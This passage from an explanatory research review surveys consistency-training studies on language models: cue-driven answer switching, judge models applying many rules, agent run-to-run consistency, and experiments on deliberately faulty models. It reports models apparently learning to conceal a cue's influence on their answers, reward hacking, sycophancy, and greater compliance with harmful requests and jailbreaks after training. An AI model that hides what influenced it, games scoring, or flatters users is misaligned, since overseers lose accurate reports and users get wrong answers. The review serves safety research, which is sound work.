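Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B on one kind of cue, a plausible argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on that kind and five new ones. BCT worked better than rate matching on the kind used in training. On the new kinds, the two methods did about equally well with Llama, but only rate matching reduced GPT-OSS's average tendency to switch to the suggested answer.

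BCT substantially reduced how often the models mentioned the cue when their answers did switch. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions for any of the new kinds of cue, although it did reduce GPT-OSS's mentions of the kind used in training. Chance could explain part of BCT's effect, because some answers switch at random, and the model then has no influence to report. If training removes many of the switches that the cue caused, random switches make up a larger share of those that remain. But on the new kinds of cue, rate matching reduced Llama's switches about as much as BCT did without the same loss of mentions, so concealment is the more likely explanation.

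Rate matching needed only 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to have a significant effect. However, rate matching required sampling 16,384 answers to those questions.

Rate matching can remove the influence of a cue, but it does not target random variation. For example, a model that refuses a request half the time with either wording already has matching rates.

### Which verdict should the others match?

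These methods treat the answer to the plain prompt as the right one, but some contradictions offer no obvious answer to treat as right. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges check 500 conversations against 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification, both one rule at a time and all together. In one conversation, an AI assistant told a user to try melatonin for a ten-year-old "for a few weeks". Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule on regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all the rules.

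The researchers counted a judge as inconsistent when its overall verdict differed from the strictest of its separate verdicts. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. They then trained Gemma 4 31B to make its overall verdict match its separate ones, which substantially reduced inconsistency. They note that training the separate verdicts to match the overall one would be equally valid.

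The direction matters because the stricter verdicts aren't necessarily right. If a judge wrongly reports a violation on 1% of separate checks and its errors are independent, checking 57 rules separately will produce at least one false alarm in 44% of conversations. Training the overall verdict to match those checks would then teach the judge to repeat the false alarms. Liao and colleagues had no agreed set of correct verdicts to show which direction was better.

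### Spreading the wrong judgment

The main objection to consistency training is that it extends whatever judgment the model starts with. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that it could make a model consistently unsafe. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this danger on 108 models that they deliberately trained to misbehave. They made these from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and each of the 108 had one of four faults. They then did 602 runs, applying one of seven consistency methods in each.

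The faults were reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored), emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice), reliance on misleading clues, and sycophancy (here, a tendency to confirm a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem). The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, over 20 runs per method.

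| Fault | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on misleading clues | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

BCT's increase in sycophancy could be due to chance, but ACT's was statistically significant. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only a quarter of the runs.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that appear in only some versions of a prompt and strengthens faults that appear in nearly all of them. In a control experiment that partly supports this, they trained models on the models' own most likely answers, without selecting or refining them. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, but sycophancy barely changed. Some of the improvements therefore come from simply training a model on its own answers, while selecting and refining those answers seems to drive the rise in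 sycophancy.

The training also made models more compliant with harmful requests. On a compliance test scored from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their sycophancy results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered plain prompts well, whereas the sycophantic models in the newer study often misbehaved on plain prompts too. Africa and Mani also found that sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training but hardly changed (−0.2 points) in the instruction-trained versions. The danger may therefore be small for a finished chat model, at least for sycophancy. All of these faults were artificial, and the researchers did not test deception.

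As a safeguard in training against jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues discarded examples where the model's answer to the plain request was unsafe. This works only if someone can recognise an unsafe answer, so it brings back some of the checking that consistency training was meant to avoid. It also helps little with borderline requests, where people disagree about the right verdict.

Consistency training can extend even a good judgment to cases where it is wrong. In a follow-up that Africa supervised, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to stay calm after a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 out of 10, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response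 to a dangerous request.

The benefits do not always carry over between studies either. In Gautam and colleagues' comparison, BCT for jailbreaks left the success rate on ClearHarm at 51%, about the same as before training. Irpan and colleagues had reduced it from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same model. Differences in the jailbreaks or training settings might explain this large gap.

### Training over the steps of a task

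None of these studies measured how often a safety verdict flips over the repeated steps of an agent's task. Gautam and colleagues tested conversations of 20 turns, but they scored frustration rather than verdicts. The work on tuning driving models described earlier also did not measure flips between frames.

The nearest work on agents is by Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*. They run an agent twice from the same starting point and compare its actions turn by turn. A pair of actions scores 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The total gives less weight to later turns:

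d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …

Here d is the score at each turn and γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.9, two runs score 1.9 if they contradict each other on the first two turns and then agree. A small network learns to predict this total from the conversation so far, and the researchers use its prediction as a reward in training.

The training reduced run-to-run variation in the agents' progress by up to 30.9% on τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, and up to 50.5% on ToolSandbox, another test of tool use. Variation fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and the agents' final progress improved in all eight.

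Abichandani and colleagues measured general behaviour rather than safety verdicts. They compared separate runs, so an agent that switched between allowing and blocking at the same steps in every run would get a perfect score.

To keep a model's verdict from switching back and forth during a single run, developers could train it on pairs of neighbouring camera frames that call for the same verdict. They would also have to include pairs that call for different verdicts, or the model could learn to keep its "safe" verdict when a child walks into the kitchen.
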